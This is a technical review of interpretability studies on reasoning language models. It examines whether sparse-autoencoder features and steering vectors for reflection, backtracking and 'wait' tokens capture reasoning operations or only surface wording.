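### How GPT-5's labels picked out directions

The SAE learned its dictionary without labels, but the researchers needed labels to identify which features related to reflection. They had GPT-5 label every step as reflection (checking earlier reasoning and stating uncertainty), backtracking (replacing the current strategy with another) or other. They then passed each labelled step's activation through the SAE, noted which features were most active, and gave those features' directions the step's label.

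GPT-5 labelled each step without seeing the problem or the preceding steps. On its own, a step such as "Wait, 180 divided by 3 is 60" doesn't show whether the model was replacing an earlier result, so the label had to depend on the wording. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5's labels with those of two other language models and a keyword search, and every pair of methods agreed on more than 85% of steps. The keyword search counts a step as reflection if it contains phrases such as "wait", "verify" or "make sure", and as backtracking if it contains "alternatively" or "another approach". This agreement suggests that the labels are consistent, but it also means that a keyword search reproduces most of them. Directions chosen with such labels may therefore track either the wording or the behaviour.

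To see how the directions relate to each other, the researchers projected them onto a plane with UMAP, a method that here places vectors close together if they point in similar directions. The directions for reflection and backtracking gathered in compact regions, while those for other steps were spread out. The researchers measured the separation with silhouette scores. If $a$ is a direction's average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group, its score is

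$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means a group is well separated from the others, and a score near 0 means it overlaps with them. Reflection and backtracking differed only modestly from each other but much more from the rest. Separation was generally greater in later layers, though it dipped slightly just before the last one. Because the published scores are rescaled across layers, they show which layers separate the groups best but not how clean the separation is.

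Chen and colleagues had already found the same pattern in the same model without an SAE. They plotted the activations at the line breaks and labelled the steps using keywords. In layer 20, steps that carried the solution forward hardly overlapped with the others, while reflection and changes of approach lay close together. The dictionary therefore reproduces a grouping already visible in the activations. The overlap between reflection and backtracking could reflect shared reasoning or shared wording, since both behaviours involve reconsidering earlier work and both tend to start with a few stock phrases.

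### What the identifiability theorem assumes

Zhang and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to trust the dictionary. Their theorem supposes that each activation $h$ at a line break is a sum of a few directions from a fixed true dictionary $W$, plus bounded noise:

$$h = Wa + \varepsilon$$

The vector $a$ says how strongly each direction is present. The theorem makes four further assumptions:

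- Incoherence: the cosine similarity between any two true directions is at most $\mu$ in size, where $\mu < 1$.
- Sparsity: at most $k$ directions are active at once, and $k < c/\mu$ for a universal constant $c$.
- Activation: the SAE uses ReLU.
- Separation: every nonzero entry of $a$ has a size of at least $\alpha > 0$.

Under these assumptions, as the number of samples approaches infinity, any local optimum of the SAE's training loss recovers the true directions, but not their order or lengths. The first two assumptions limit each other. Even without noise, the proof requires $(2k-1)\mu$ to be below 1, so if two directions have a similarity of 0.1, at most five directions can be active at once.

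The theorem does not establish what the directions mean. If the activations at line breaks were sums of directions for possible next words, such as "Wait", "So" and "Therefore", they could satisfy all four assumptions, and the SAE would then recover a dictionary of sentence openings. Zhang and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the columns of $W$ are "latent behavior directions".

The proof also avoids much of the difficulty of training an SAE. It starts from an encoder built with the true dictionary, which already identifies the active directions, and shows that the best decoder for that encoder is the true dictionary. In practice, training has to find the encoder and decoder together. The proof's first step uses $\alpha$ as an upper limit on the active entries, although the theorem defines it as a lower limit. Both limits can hold only if all active entries have the same size.

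Nobody can observe the true dictionary, so the researchers checked the assumptions on the one their SAE had learned. They considered it a reliable substitute because the SAE reconstructs the activations well. But training rewards sparsity, so a sparse result is not independent evidence that the true representation is sparse. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right dictionary either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four types of SAE on synthetic data with known features. Three of the four types found only 7–9% of the true features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

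### Amplifying and removing the reflection vector

For the main intervention, Zhang and colleagues discarded directions that were strongly active for more than one behaviour and averaged the remaining reflection directions into a single reflection vector $w$. During each response, they changed the activation at the end of every step:

$$h' = h - w(w^\top h)$$

The product $w^\top h$ measures how far the activation $h$ points along $w$. If $w$ has length one, subtracting the component of $h$ along $w$ removes it, while adding it doubles it. In a published example, the model converts the point (0, 3) to polar coordinates. It reaches the correct answer with four reflection steps normally, six when the component is doubled, and two when it is removed.

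The researchers also varied the strength of the intervention on AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems. They give the formula as $h' = h - \alpha\, w(w^\top h)$, where $\alpha$ is now the strength.

| $\alpha$ | Component along $w$, formula as printed | Component along $w$ with a plus sign | Reflection steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 2.5 times normal | −0.5 times normal | 58.6 |
| −1 | Doubled | Removed | 73.6 |
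| 0 | Normal | Normal | 90.5 |
| 1 | Removed | Doubled | 131.0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 times normal | 2.5 times normal | 166.9 |

Under the printed formula, removing the component would increase reflection steps from 90.5 to 131, the opposite of what happens in the polar-coordinates example. Changing the minus sign to a plus makes the counts agree with the example, so the minus sign is probably a misprint.

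Read this way, the results show a clear effect of the intervention's strength, which a single before-and-after comparison could not show. Removing the component altogether still leaves 73.6 reflection steps, or 81% of the normal number, so most of the model's reflection does not depend on this direction at this position. The direction is an average of several dictionary entries, so the result does not show that any single feature controls reflection.

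The researchers then applied the same directions, learned from maths problems, to the science questions in GPQA Diamond and to KnowLogic, a benchmark of commonsense and logical reasoning.

| Benchmark and behaviour | Normal | Amplified | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, reflection | 53.2 | 62.8 | 45.4 |
| GPQA Diamond, backtracking | 11.8 | 20.3 | 6.5 |
| KnowLogic, reflection | 35.6 | 51.0 | 26.0 |
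| KnowLogic, backtracking | 5.4 | 9.4 | 2.3 |

All eight changes go in the expected direction, which is good evidence that the vectors do not represent mathematical subject matter. This result does not help determine whether they represent a behaviour or only its cue words, because a model can write "Wait" about chemistry as easily as about geometry.

### Changing the first word of the next step

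These results may have a simpler explanation, which is that RISE only shifts the scores for the first token of each new step. The SAE reads the residual stream after the final layer. If RISE also intervenes there, it can only shift next-token scores, as in Fang and colleagues' last-layer steering. It intervenes only at line breaks, so the next token is the first one of a new step.

A step that opens with "Wait" will usually go on to a check, and a labeller who sees only that step will probably call it reflection. The vector could therefore produce the entire increase from 58.6 to 166.9 steps just by making more steps open with words like this. The size of the change depends on the activation at each line break, so the vector does more than add a fixed bonus to certain words, but this shows only that its effect on the opening words varies with context.

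In SEAL, Chen and colleagues tried to reduce reflection and changes of approach in the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. In one condition, they targeted the words directly by lowering the scores of words such as "wait" and "alternatively". In another, they added a steering vector at the line breaks in layer 20. The vector was the difference between the average activations for ordinary steps and for steps that reflect or change approach.

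| Condition | MATH-500, most likely token each time | MATH-500, sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 67.0% | 79.9% |
| Lower scores for cue words | 76.6% | 80.3% |
| Steering in layer 20 | 78.0% | 81.6% |

When the model always wrote its most likely token, the word penalty produced most of the gain. With sampling, the usual way to run these models, both effects were small. Chen and colleagues also found that the penalised model worded more of its reflection differently, while steering reduced these reworded steps too. This is some evidence that a direction in a middle layer captures more than particular words.

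That evidence does not apply to RISE's main intervention. Chen and colleagues found that steering worked best in the middle-to-late layers, and say that the final layers mainly prepare the next token. Even their own vector needed little information beyond each step's opening word, since a vector made by labelling steps only by whether they began with "Wait" or "Alternatively" did just as well on MATH-500. To show that RISE's directions capture reflection, RISE's researchers could repeat the intervention in a middle layer while holding the opening word of each step fixed.

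### The confidence vector

RISE was meant to discover behaviours that are hard to define by keywords, and Zhang and colleagues chose confidence as their example. They gave each of the 2,048 directions a score and adjusted the scores to minimise the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. This entropy is low when one token gets nearly all the probability. With $S$ as the list of scores and $W_{\text{dec}}$ as the dictionary, the search was for

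$$\arg\min_S\; \mathbb{E}\Big[-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big], \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(h + S\,W_{\text{dec}})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the part of the model after the SAE's layer, and $p_k$ is the probability of token $k$. The highest-scoring directions gave the confidence vector. They lay close together in the UMAP plot, partly in the regions for reflection and backtracking.

This search needed no labelled steps. But the researchers again used the last layer and the activations at line breaks, so the entropy they minimised measured uncertainty about how the next step begins. A model can split its probability between "So" and "Therefore" while strongly favouring one answer. Calling the result a confidence vector requires evidence that it also affects the model's confidence in its solution.

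On AIME 2025, the vector cut reflection from 90.5 steps to 33.8 and backtracking from 35.5 to 5.9, a much larger reduction than the reflection vector achieved at any strength. Steps had often begun with "Wait" or "Alternatively", but with the intervention more began with numbers and other tokens typical of calculation. One would expect this change from an intervention that acts on the first token, whether or not the model has an internal state of confidence.

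The results on GPQA Diamond and KnowLogic are harder to interpret, because the "positive" direction increases reflection and the "negative" direction reduces it. On GPQA Diamond, the positive direction raises reflection from 53.2 to 61.4 steps, and the negative direction lowers it to 37.3. The labels may be reversed. Alternatively, the activations may usually point away from the confidence vector, in which case doubling the component along that vector would make the model less confident, and removing the component would make the model more confident.

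In a further experiment, the researchers combined the top three confidence vectors, learning a separate mixture for each problem at test time. They report accuracy gains of up to 4.66 percentage points with 13.69% fewer tokens. The method may be useful in practice, but the extra fitting makes it a poor test of what any one vector represents.

### How much work the reflection text does

The confidence vector reduced reflection steps by 63% and backtracking steps by 83%, while accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, or from seven correct answers to six. The missing steps may have contributed little to the solutions, but 30 problems are too few to rule out a real loss of several percentage points, which would be large for a model that solves only seven.

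Larger studies suggest that much reflection is redundant. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on five maths benchmarks and located every point where a model stated a possible final answer. They counted the text between two such answers as reflection. More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and the share that replaced a wrong answer with a right one was mostly below 2%. The text after the first answer made up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. This definition of reflection leaves out corrections that a model makes before its first answer, such as changing the speed from 50 km/h to 60 before using it in the next calculation.

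In *ReflCtrl*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) suppressed reflection throughout the response, again by changing activations only where a new step begins. The table shows the results for their strongest suppression, averaged over ten runs on each benchmark.

| Model | Tokens, GSM8K | Accuracy, GSM8K | Tokens, MATH-500 | Accuracy, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | −48.5% | −1.75 points | −31.6% | −3.84 points |
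| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | −43.2% | −0.08 points | −32.2% | −2.22 points |
| QwQ-32B | −32.4% | −0.14 points | −20.9% | −0.34 points |

On GSM8K's easy school problems, the two larger models lost almost nothing. The losses were bigger on MATH-500, especially for the smallest model. RISE used a still smaller model on harder problems, so its small sample could plausibly have hidden a real loss. Yan and colleagues also found that the Llama model's token predictions had higher entropy in steps just before a reflection than in other steps (an average of 0.73 compared with 0.60). This moderate difference suggests that reflection is partly a response to uncertainty and not just a habit of style.

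Experiments that suppress reasoning words have produced conflicting results. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports that penalising words such as "wait", "hmm" and "but" barely changed accuracy on MATH-500. But when Galichin and colleagues banned ten reasoning words, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell sharply. The models and word lists differed, and AIME's greater difficulty may also matter.

These results limit what we can learn about a feature by counting reflection steps. If most reflections confirm an existing answer, an intervention can remove dozens of them without affecting any step that finds and repairs an error. The model may also have finished checking before it writes "Wait", in which case deleting the text would not remove the check. A better test would be to insert a wrong intermediate result into a solution and measure whether suppressing the feature makes the model less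 likely to correct it, whatever words it uses.

### A dictionary for what each step adds

A feature that represents a reasoning operation should reflect what a step adds to the steps before it. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, designed an SAE to capture this. The encoder, a small language model that starts as a copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B or Llama-3.2-1B, reads the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and compresses them into one vector. A further layer turns that vector into a sparse code. The decoder, also a language model, receives the code, the problem and the earlier steps, and has to write out the current step.

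If $s_k$ is the current step, $C_k$ the text before it and $\hat{h}_k$ the sparse code, training minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log P\big(t_i \mid C_k, \hat{h}_k, t_{<i}\big) + \lambda \lVert \hat{h}_k \rVert_1$$

where $t_1, \dots, t_T$ are the tokens of $s_k$. The first term rewards reproducing the text, and the second penalises activity in the code. Since the decoder can already see the context, the code saves capacity by leaving out anything the context contains. Yang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ automatically to reach a target level of sparsity, and add a little noise to the code so that it cannot rely on tiny numerical differences.

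In the train example, the decoder already has the 180 km, the 3 hours and the mistaken 50 km/h. To reproduce "Wait, 180 divided by 3 is 60", it might only need a code that means "object, then divide distance by time", and could calculate the 60 itself. Such a code would be close to a representation of an operation. If the decoder is bad at division, however, including the 60 in the code would be safer. The code also has to convey that the step starts with "Wait" and not "Actually", because the loss counts every word and the decoder doesn't already have the wording.

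Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers to predict four properties of a step from its code. For comparison, they also trained classifiers on features from a token-level SAE, either taken at the step's last token or combined over the whole step.

| Property | Simple baseline | Token-level SAE, combined | Step-level SAE, Qwen | Step-level SAE, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, GSM8K | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.6% | 80.6% |
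| Correctness, MATH-500 | 70.7% | 86.9% | 82.7% | 86.2% |
| Logical connection to earlier steps, MATH-500 | 55.1% | 67.4% | 76.6% | 71.9% |
| Error in step length, GSM8K | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Perplexity of first token, GSM8K | 61.0 | 61.6 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the classifier is choosing between, so lower is better. By far the largest improvements are in length and first token, which are surface properties of the text. These improvements are also the least surprising, because the code must contain this information for the decoder to reproduce the step. The results for correctness are mixed, with token-level features slightly ahead on MATH-500. Among properties of the reasoning, logical connection shows the clearest improvement, though its labels came from GPT-4o-mini.

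The experiment by Yang and colleagues cannot show that language models have some awareness of whether a step is correct before they write it, as the researchers infer, because the encoder receives the finished step. Their method also differs from an ordinary SAE because they trained the encoder and decoder for this task. The code therefore describes the text of a step as the trained encoder represents it, and need not match anything inside the model that wrote the step.

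Another experiment came close to a direct test for operations. The researchers took the code of one step and had the decoder use it in the context of a different problem. They asked three language models to rate, from 1 to 5, how independent the resulting text was of the original problem, and the average ratings were between 4.91 and 4.99. This is good evidence that the code leaves out the background. But the researchers told the raters to give high scores even to nonsense if it did not repeat the original context, so the ratings do not show that the new text carried out the same operation. A useful check for the train problem would be to move the code into a context with 150 km and 3 hours. An answer of 50 would suggest that the code stands for division, and an answer of 60 would suggest that it stores the original result.

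The researchers do give one example where swapping parts of the code between steps changed the order of operations or the direction of the reasoning, while changing the parts the steps shared affected only wording and syntax. This is the kind of evidence the question needs, but they did not measure how often it happens. On average, 16% to 29% of the code's entries are active, far more than in most SAE codes, so a step corresponds to a large combination of entries. At their preferred sparsity, the researchers predicted the activity of individual entries from recurring patterns in the text with F1 scores of 73 to 79 out of 100, which suggests that many entries follow the wording closely.

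The code helped choose between answers. Yang and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem and weighted each one's vote by its predicted correctness. This raised the two small models' accuracy by 0.6 to 3.3 points over a plain majority vote on three sets of school maths problems. It made little difference on larger models, where the biggest gain, on AIME 2024, again amounted to a single problem.

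## Comparing models with and without reasoning training

A language model's training text contains the word "wait" many times before any reasoning training, so a feature that appears only after reasoning training would seem to represent more than the word. Galichin and colleagues argued this way about 46 features, which they chose by hand from those most active near ten reasoning words. They report that these features are almost absent from Llama 3.1 8B, the base model from which DeepSeek made its reasoning model.

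### One dictionary trained in stages

The researchers first trained an SAE on the base model while it read SlimPajama, a large collection of general text. They then continued training the same SAE after changing the model, the text or both. Each further stage used 30% as many tokens as the original training. A feature counted as present if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in the new dictionary. (Cosine similarity is 1 for parallel directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

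| Model | Text | Present, of the 200 candidates | Present, of the 46 chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | General | 6% | 0% |
| Reasoning | General | 9% | 0% |
| Base | Reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
| Reasoning, after a stage on the base model with traces | Reasoning traces | 78% | 60% |
| Reasoning, after a stage on general text | Reasoning traces | 73% | 51% |

Galichin and colleagues conclude that most of the features emerge only with reasoning training, and that neither the reasoning model nor the reasoning text alone is enough for them to appear.

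A feature can be missing from an SAE's dictionary even when the model has it. In the second row, the SAE was trained on the reasoning model's activations on general text, and its dictionary contained none of the 46 features that the researchers had found in that model. This is likely because general text rarely resembles R1's traces, and an SAE mainly learns features that are frequent in its training data, as with the London boroughs missing from Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary. The base model's 0% on general text is therefore almost no evidence about whether it has the features.

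The frequency of words like "wait" and "maybe" can't explain the third row, though. R1's traces are full of them, yet only 4% of the features appeared when the base model processed those traces. The SAE in the last row also had only one stage of training on traces, but it contained 51% of the features. Something about the reasoning model's activations evidently matters too.

Training may have only rotated the features' directions, which can happen without changing what they represent. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that their threshold would miss a feature rotated this way. They also give no match rate for features unrelated to reasoning. If training moved most of layer 19's directions this far, a low rate for these 46 would not be remarkable. Even when the SAE was trained on the reasoning model and reasoning text, 40% to 49% of the features were missing, which the researchers attribute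 to continuing to train an existing SAE instead of training a new one.

Even if the features are new, they could still concern wording. A model that learns to write "Wait" after a full stop in a maths solution needs some internal state that makes the word likely there, and a base model has little need for that state. The state would be new whether or not the model also checked its work.

The second row is slight evidence against the broader labels. General text contains plenty of doubt and second thoughts, so a feature for uncertainty in general might well have gained an entry when the reasoning model read general text, but none of the 46 features did. They may respond to the way R1 expresses doubt while solving problems, although an SAE trained on general text could also have divided doubt among different entries.

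### A backtracking direction in the base model

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied the same two models without an SAE and found more continuity. They had the reasoning model answer 300 prompts, and GPT-4o marked the sentences in which it backtracked. They then computed a steering vector from layer 10:

$$v = \text{mean activation before backtracking} - \text{mean activation overall}$$

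The vector worked best when computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually near the start of the preceding sentence. There were two versions of the vector, one computed from the reasoning model's activations and one from the base model's activations as it read the same text.

The vector from the base model made the reasoning model backtrack about as much as the reasoning model's own vector did. Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Ward and colleagues infer that reasoning training repurposed a representation the base model already had.

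A similarity of 0.74 would only just have passed the threshold in the stage-wise comparison, even though Ward and colleagues averaged over many examples, which should remove noise that a single dictionary entry retains. The layers and methods differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they make rotation a practical concern. An SAE might also have no entry for this direction, because the direction is present to some degree in most of the model's activations and a sparsity penalty discourages entries that are active nearly everywhere.

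It is unclear whether the direction represents more than the next word. The researchers projected the base model's vector onto the output vocabulary and found no meaningful boost for "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did boost these words, but were worse at steering. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the vector acts directly on the next-token scores. But a change in layer 10 passes through 22 more layers, any of which could turn it into a higher score for "Wait".

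The measure of success was also a word count, the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". Ward and colleagues checked it against GPT-4o's labels. Without steering, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the sentences flagged by keyword as backtracking. At the strongest steering this fell to 48%, so some of the added "waits" may not have marked real backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of the flagged sentences to be real backtracking, and noticed that GPT-4o sometimes labelled such sentences as uncertainty.

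Steering vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem had much less effect, as did adding the model's average activation. Random noise also had some effect, and the researchers noticed that the model still wrote coherently but tended to backtrack more, which makes it harder to say how specific the direction's role is. The direction is also a poor detector of backtracking, since the model sometimes backtracks when it is absent and continues normally when it is present. Ward and colleagues therefore describe the direction as one of several possible triggers.

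This result is compatible with new features emerging in layer 19. Training could leave an early state mostly unchanged and build a new path from it to the word "Wait".

### What training changes in the MLPs

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, searched for new computation of this sort. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which DeepSeek made from it. In each of the 28 layers they trained a transcoder to predict only what reasoning training had added to the MLP's output:

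$$\mathrm{MLP}_{\text{reasoning}}(x) \approx \mathrm{MLP}_{\text{base}}(x) + T(x)$$

Here $T$ is the transcoder, with 8,192 features per layer. When the researchers put the base model's MLPs into the reasoning model without transcoders, it showed little sign of reasoning. Adding the transcoders restored the long responses and typically 50–90% of the accuracy gained in training. The features therefore describe much of what the training changed, whereas dictionary entries found in only one model might not.

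Most of these features appear unrelated to reasoning. A language model sorted a sample of 7,000 features by the text that activated them, placing about 48% under general language, such as punctuation and common words, 37% under technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 8.6% under reasoning behaviours. Some of the reasoning features promote words such as "Wait", some fire on particular reasoning phrases, and others fire at more abstract stages, such as when the model revisits an assumption.

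The classification is rough, as Hu and colleagues say. The activating text shows when the new computation happens but not what it does. A transcoder feature that improves the model's algebra would fire on algebra, so the judge would label it as mathematics even though it performs an operation.

Hu and colleagues also traced the production of "wait" and similar words to about 5,600 features, or 2.4% of the total. Removing these features from the transcoders cut response length by more than half, with no loss of accuracy on three of four benchmarks. Suppressing them in the original reasoning model also shortened its responses but slightly reduced accuracy. In this model, the features that produce hesitation words seem largely separable from whatever else the training improved, so studying features around "wait" may be a poor way to find out why the answers got better.

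Such a comparison also misses whatever the two models share. A base model trained on mathematics can already divide 180 by 3. If reasoning training doesn't change how the model does this, the comparison won't reveal a feature for it, however important the division is to the solution.

### Steering a base model at chosen moments

If base models can already carry out reasoning steps, reasoning training might mainly teach them when to do so. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* by steering base models with a small set of vectors, one for each type of reasoning step.

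They found the types by averaging the activations over each sentence of a reasoning model's output and training a pooled SAE on the averages. They used 430,122 sentences per model and chose dictionaries of only 5 to 15 entries, with at most three active per sentence. OpenAI's o4-mini then gave each entry a name based on example sentences, such as "Problem Restatement", "Numeric Computation" or "Metacognitive Self-Prompts".

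These names sound like operations and behaviours, but the prompt had told o4-mini to look for a "precise cognitive function". A human annotator named the 15 entries for one model without seeing o4-mini's names. Eight names matched o4-mini's, six partly matched and one did not. Where they differed, the human tended to name the content, writing "Calculate physical properties", for example, where o4-mini wrote "Applying Known Formulas". Venhoff and colleagues think o4-mini's names capture the mechanism better. Alternatively, an entry's example sentences may share both a subject and a function, and then examples alone can't show which of them the entry tracks. In the smallest model, one entry is even called "Legal Findings and Conclusions".

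The researchers retrained one SAE five times to check whether the entries depend on chance. On average, 93.3% of its directions matched between runs at a similarity of 0.7, compared with about 30% in earlier work on large SAEs. But they also mention that directions within the same small SAE usually had similarities near 1. If this was true of the retrained SAE, nearly any two directions would have matched, and the test would be weak evidence of stability.

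Venhoff and colleagues trained the steering vectors separately instead of using the SAE's own directions, because the directions that explain variation in activations may not be the ones that affect the output. They ran a reasoning model's solutions through its base model and found the tokens that the base model would not have predicted. They used the SAE to assign each of these positions to a type of step. For each type, they trained a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made the reasoning model's token more likely. A small network set how strongly the vector was applied.

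The resulting hybrid writes with the base model, but the reasoning model runs alongside it. Where both predict the same next token, the base model continues unsteered. Where they differ, the SAE reads the reasoning model's activation, picks a type of step, and the matching vector steers the base model. The researchers measured how much of the accuracy gap this closed:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{reasoning} - \text{base}}$$

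On GSM8K, for example, the 7-billion-parameter base model scored 71.5%, the hybrid 90.7% and the reasoning model 93.4%, so the hybrid recovered 88% of the gap.

| Reasoning model | Training | Gap recovered, GSM8K | Gap recovered, MATH-500 | Tokens steered, MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 0.5B | Reinforcement learning | 83% | 95% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71% | 83% | 4.9% |
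| Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B | Reinforcement learning | 88% | 50% | 5.9% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero 32B | Reinforcement learning | 94% | 60% | 12.2% |
| R1-Distill 1.5B | Distillation | −3% | 6% | 12.0% |
| R1-Distill 8B | Distillation | −3% | 1% | 12.5% |
| R1-Distill 14B | Distillation | 22% | 18% | 12.9% |
| R1-Distill 32B | Distillation | 32% | 15% | 23.4% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 29% | 14% | 22.7% |

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for good attempts of its own, while distillation trains it to imitate a stronger model's text. Average recovery, including a third set of 1,000 maths problems, was 76% for the models trained by reinforcement learning alone. Venhoff and colleagues give 11% for distillation, which matches their table only if QwQ-32B is included. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use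 steps it can already perform, and that distillation changes the steps themselves.

The choice of vector matters. In two of the pairs trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH-500. Picking the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the trained vectors with random directions made the hybrid worse than the base model.

Venhoff and colleagues also argue that steering so few tokens cannot simply give the model its answers. This is plausible, but a few tokens can determine how each step begins. Each vector is trained to make the reasoning model's next token more likely, so the vectors may work mainly by supplying opening words, as RISE's might. The hybrid also receives a signal whenever the reasoning model would have written something different, which is itself useful. Steering at random positions recovered none of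 the gap for the 1.5-billion-parameter pair and 28% for the 32-billion-parameter pair.

Prompting may also account for some of the gap. The base models received only the question, while the reasoning models were also told to reason step by step. The ablations did not include a base model given the same instruction, so it is unclear how much the instruction alone would have narrowed the gap.

Even so, the reinforcement learning results are good evidence that much of the ability to solve these problems existed before that training. They also suggest that the vectors play a limited role. A vector for numeric computation can make a calculation the next step, but it is the same for every problem and doesn't encode specific numbers such as 180 and 3, so the base model still has to do the division. Such a vector would represent the type of step to take, and the base model would perform the operation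 using weights that reasoning training may hardly have changed.

The 8-billion-parameter distilled model in the table is the one Galichin and Ward examined, and its hybrid recovered almost nothing. This is consistent with the new features in layer 19 and with the finding that neither backtracking vector worked in the base model. But Venhoff and colleagues caution that their way of training vectors may work poorly on distilled models.

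### Features active just before "wait"

A feature that fires on "Wait" might merely record that the word is there. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, avoided this problem by looking at the last token before it. They used a crosscoder, a kind of SAE that reads two models at once and describes both with one list of features. Each feature has a direction for each model, and the lengths of the two directions indicate where it belongs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) gives the usual measure:

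$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{trained}} \rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means the models share the feature, and a value near 1 means it belongs to the base model. A feature new to the trained model would have a value near 0.

Troitskii and colleagues trained their crosscoder on layer 15 of the same Llama pair. They cut 620 reasoning traces just before the first "wait" and estimated how much the word's probability would change if they set each feature to zero. Of 32,768 features, they kept the 50 that raised the probability most and the 50 that lowered it most. Both groups contained many features shared with the base model, but features found only in the reasoning model were more common in the group that lowered the probability. The researchers warn that this classification is imperfect, but the result is much more mixed than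 that of the stage-wise comparison, because both shared and reasoning-only features affect the same word.

The features that raise the probability of "wait" seem to represent little beyond the word itself. They fire most strongly on "wait" and "But", and strengthening them often made the model write "wait wait wait". Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these features contribute directly to producing the token and may not trigger any particular reasoning pattern. So looking one token earlier doesn't rule out the cue-word explanation, because a model has to prepare a word before writing it.

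The features that lower the probability of "Wait" are more varied. One fires on full stops at the end of a line of reasoning and another on final answers. The researchers steered with all 100 features on a single problem, which was to find three primes that add up to 100. Strengthening some of the suppressing features made the model start over or express uncertainty. Some of these continuations open with "Wait", although the researchers had selected the features for making that word less likely, which suggests that the features influence more than one word. But two of the steered continuations look more like damage than a reasoning behaviour, since the uncertain one mostly repeats "I don't know" and another drifts from prime numbers to the week's news.

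A larger test used 100 problems from MATH-500, of which the model solved 81 without steering. Troitskii and colleagues strengthened one feature at a time, and only for the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole response reduced its quality. The model solved 84, 81 and 79 problems with three features that suppress "wait", and 61 with one that promotes it. Responses were 21% to 45% longer in all four cases, so the extra text brought no clear benefit.

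"Wait" also serves different purposes at different points in a solution. *Oops, Wait* (2026) sorts each occurrence by whether it comes before or after a jump in the probability of the answer. The word usually introduces a new thought or an alternative before the jump, and a check after it, when the model has generally reached its solution. A feature that prepares the model to write "wait" should be active before both kinds of occurrence, while a feature for checking should be active mainly before those that follow the jump. Troitskii and colleagues averaged over every first "wait", so their selection does not separate the two cases.

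### The same model with and without thinking

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) kept the model fixed and varied only whether it wrote out its reasoning. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the reasoning model in Hu's comparison. In Thinking mode it wrote a chain of thought as usual, and in NoThinking mode they forced it to leave the chain of thought empty and give its solution immediately. They trained a separate SAE on layer 13 for each mode and ranked the features by their total activation over all tokens.

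The leading feature in Thinking mode, number 4416, fires strongly on "8.97 squared is about", "Wait, let's see" and a remark that an approach isn't working. Cheng and colleagues call it a reasoning monitor. The leading feature in NoThinking mode fires on LaTeX, the code used to typeset formulas, and they call it a structural formatter. They infer that the model relies on verbal deduction in Thinking mode and on manipulating symbols in NoThinking mode.

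Differences in how often formulas appear could produce the same contrast, because each SAE was trained only on text from its own mode, and direct solutions contain proportionally more formulas. Calculating, hesitating and giving up on an approach are quite different activities, but the three examples for feature 4416 clearly share the informal style of a chain of thought. The feature's average activity was almost the same on easy, medium and hard problems, as one would expect if it marked that style.

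The researchers then suppressed the three most active Thinking features while the model wrote its chain of thought. The table shows the changes from normal output. Reasoning markers are 16 words and phrases, such as "wait", "maybe" and "let me", and lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words.

| Measure | Feature 28634 | Feature 4416 | Feature 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
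| Reasoning markers per 1,000 tokens | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
| LaTeX per 1,000 tokens | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Boxed answers retained | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Lexical diversity | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the same features support both reasoning and formal notation. They interpret the longer text as a sign that the model adds phrases such as "Let me think" to compensate for its normal reasoning being blocked.

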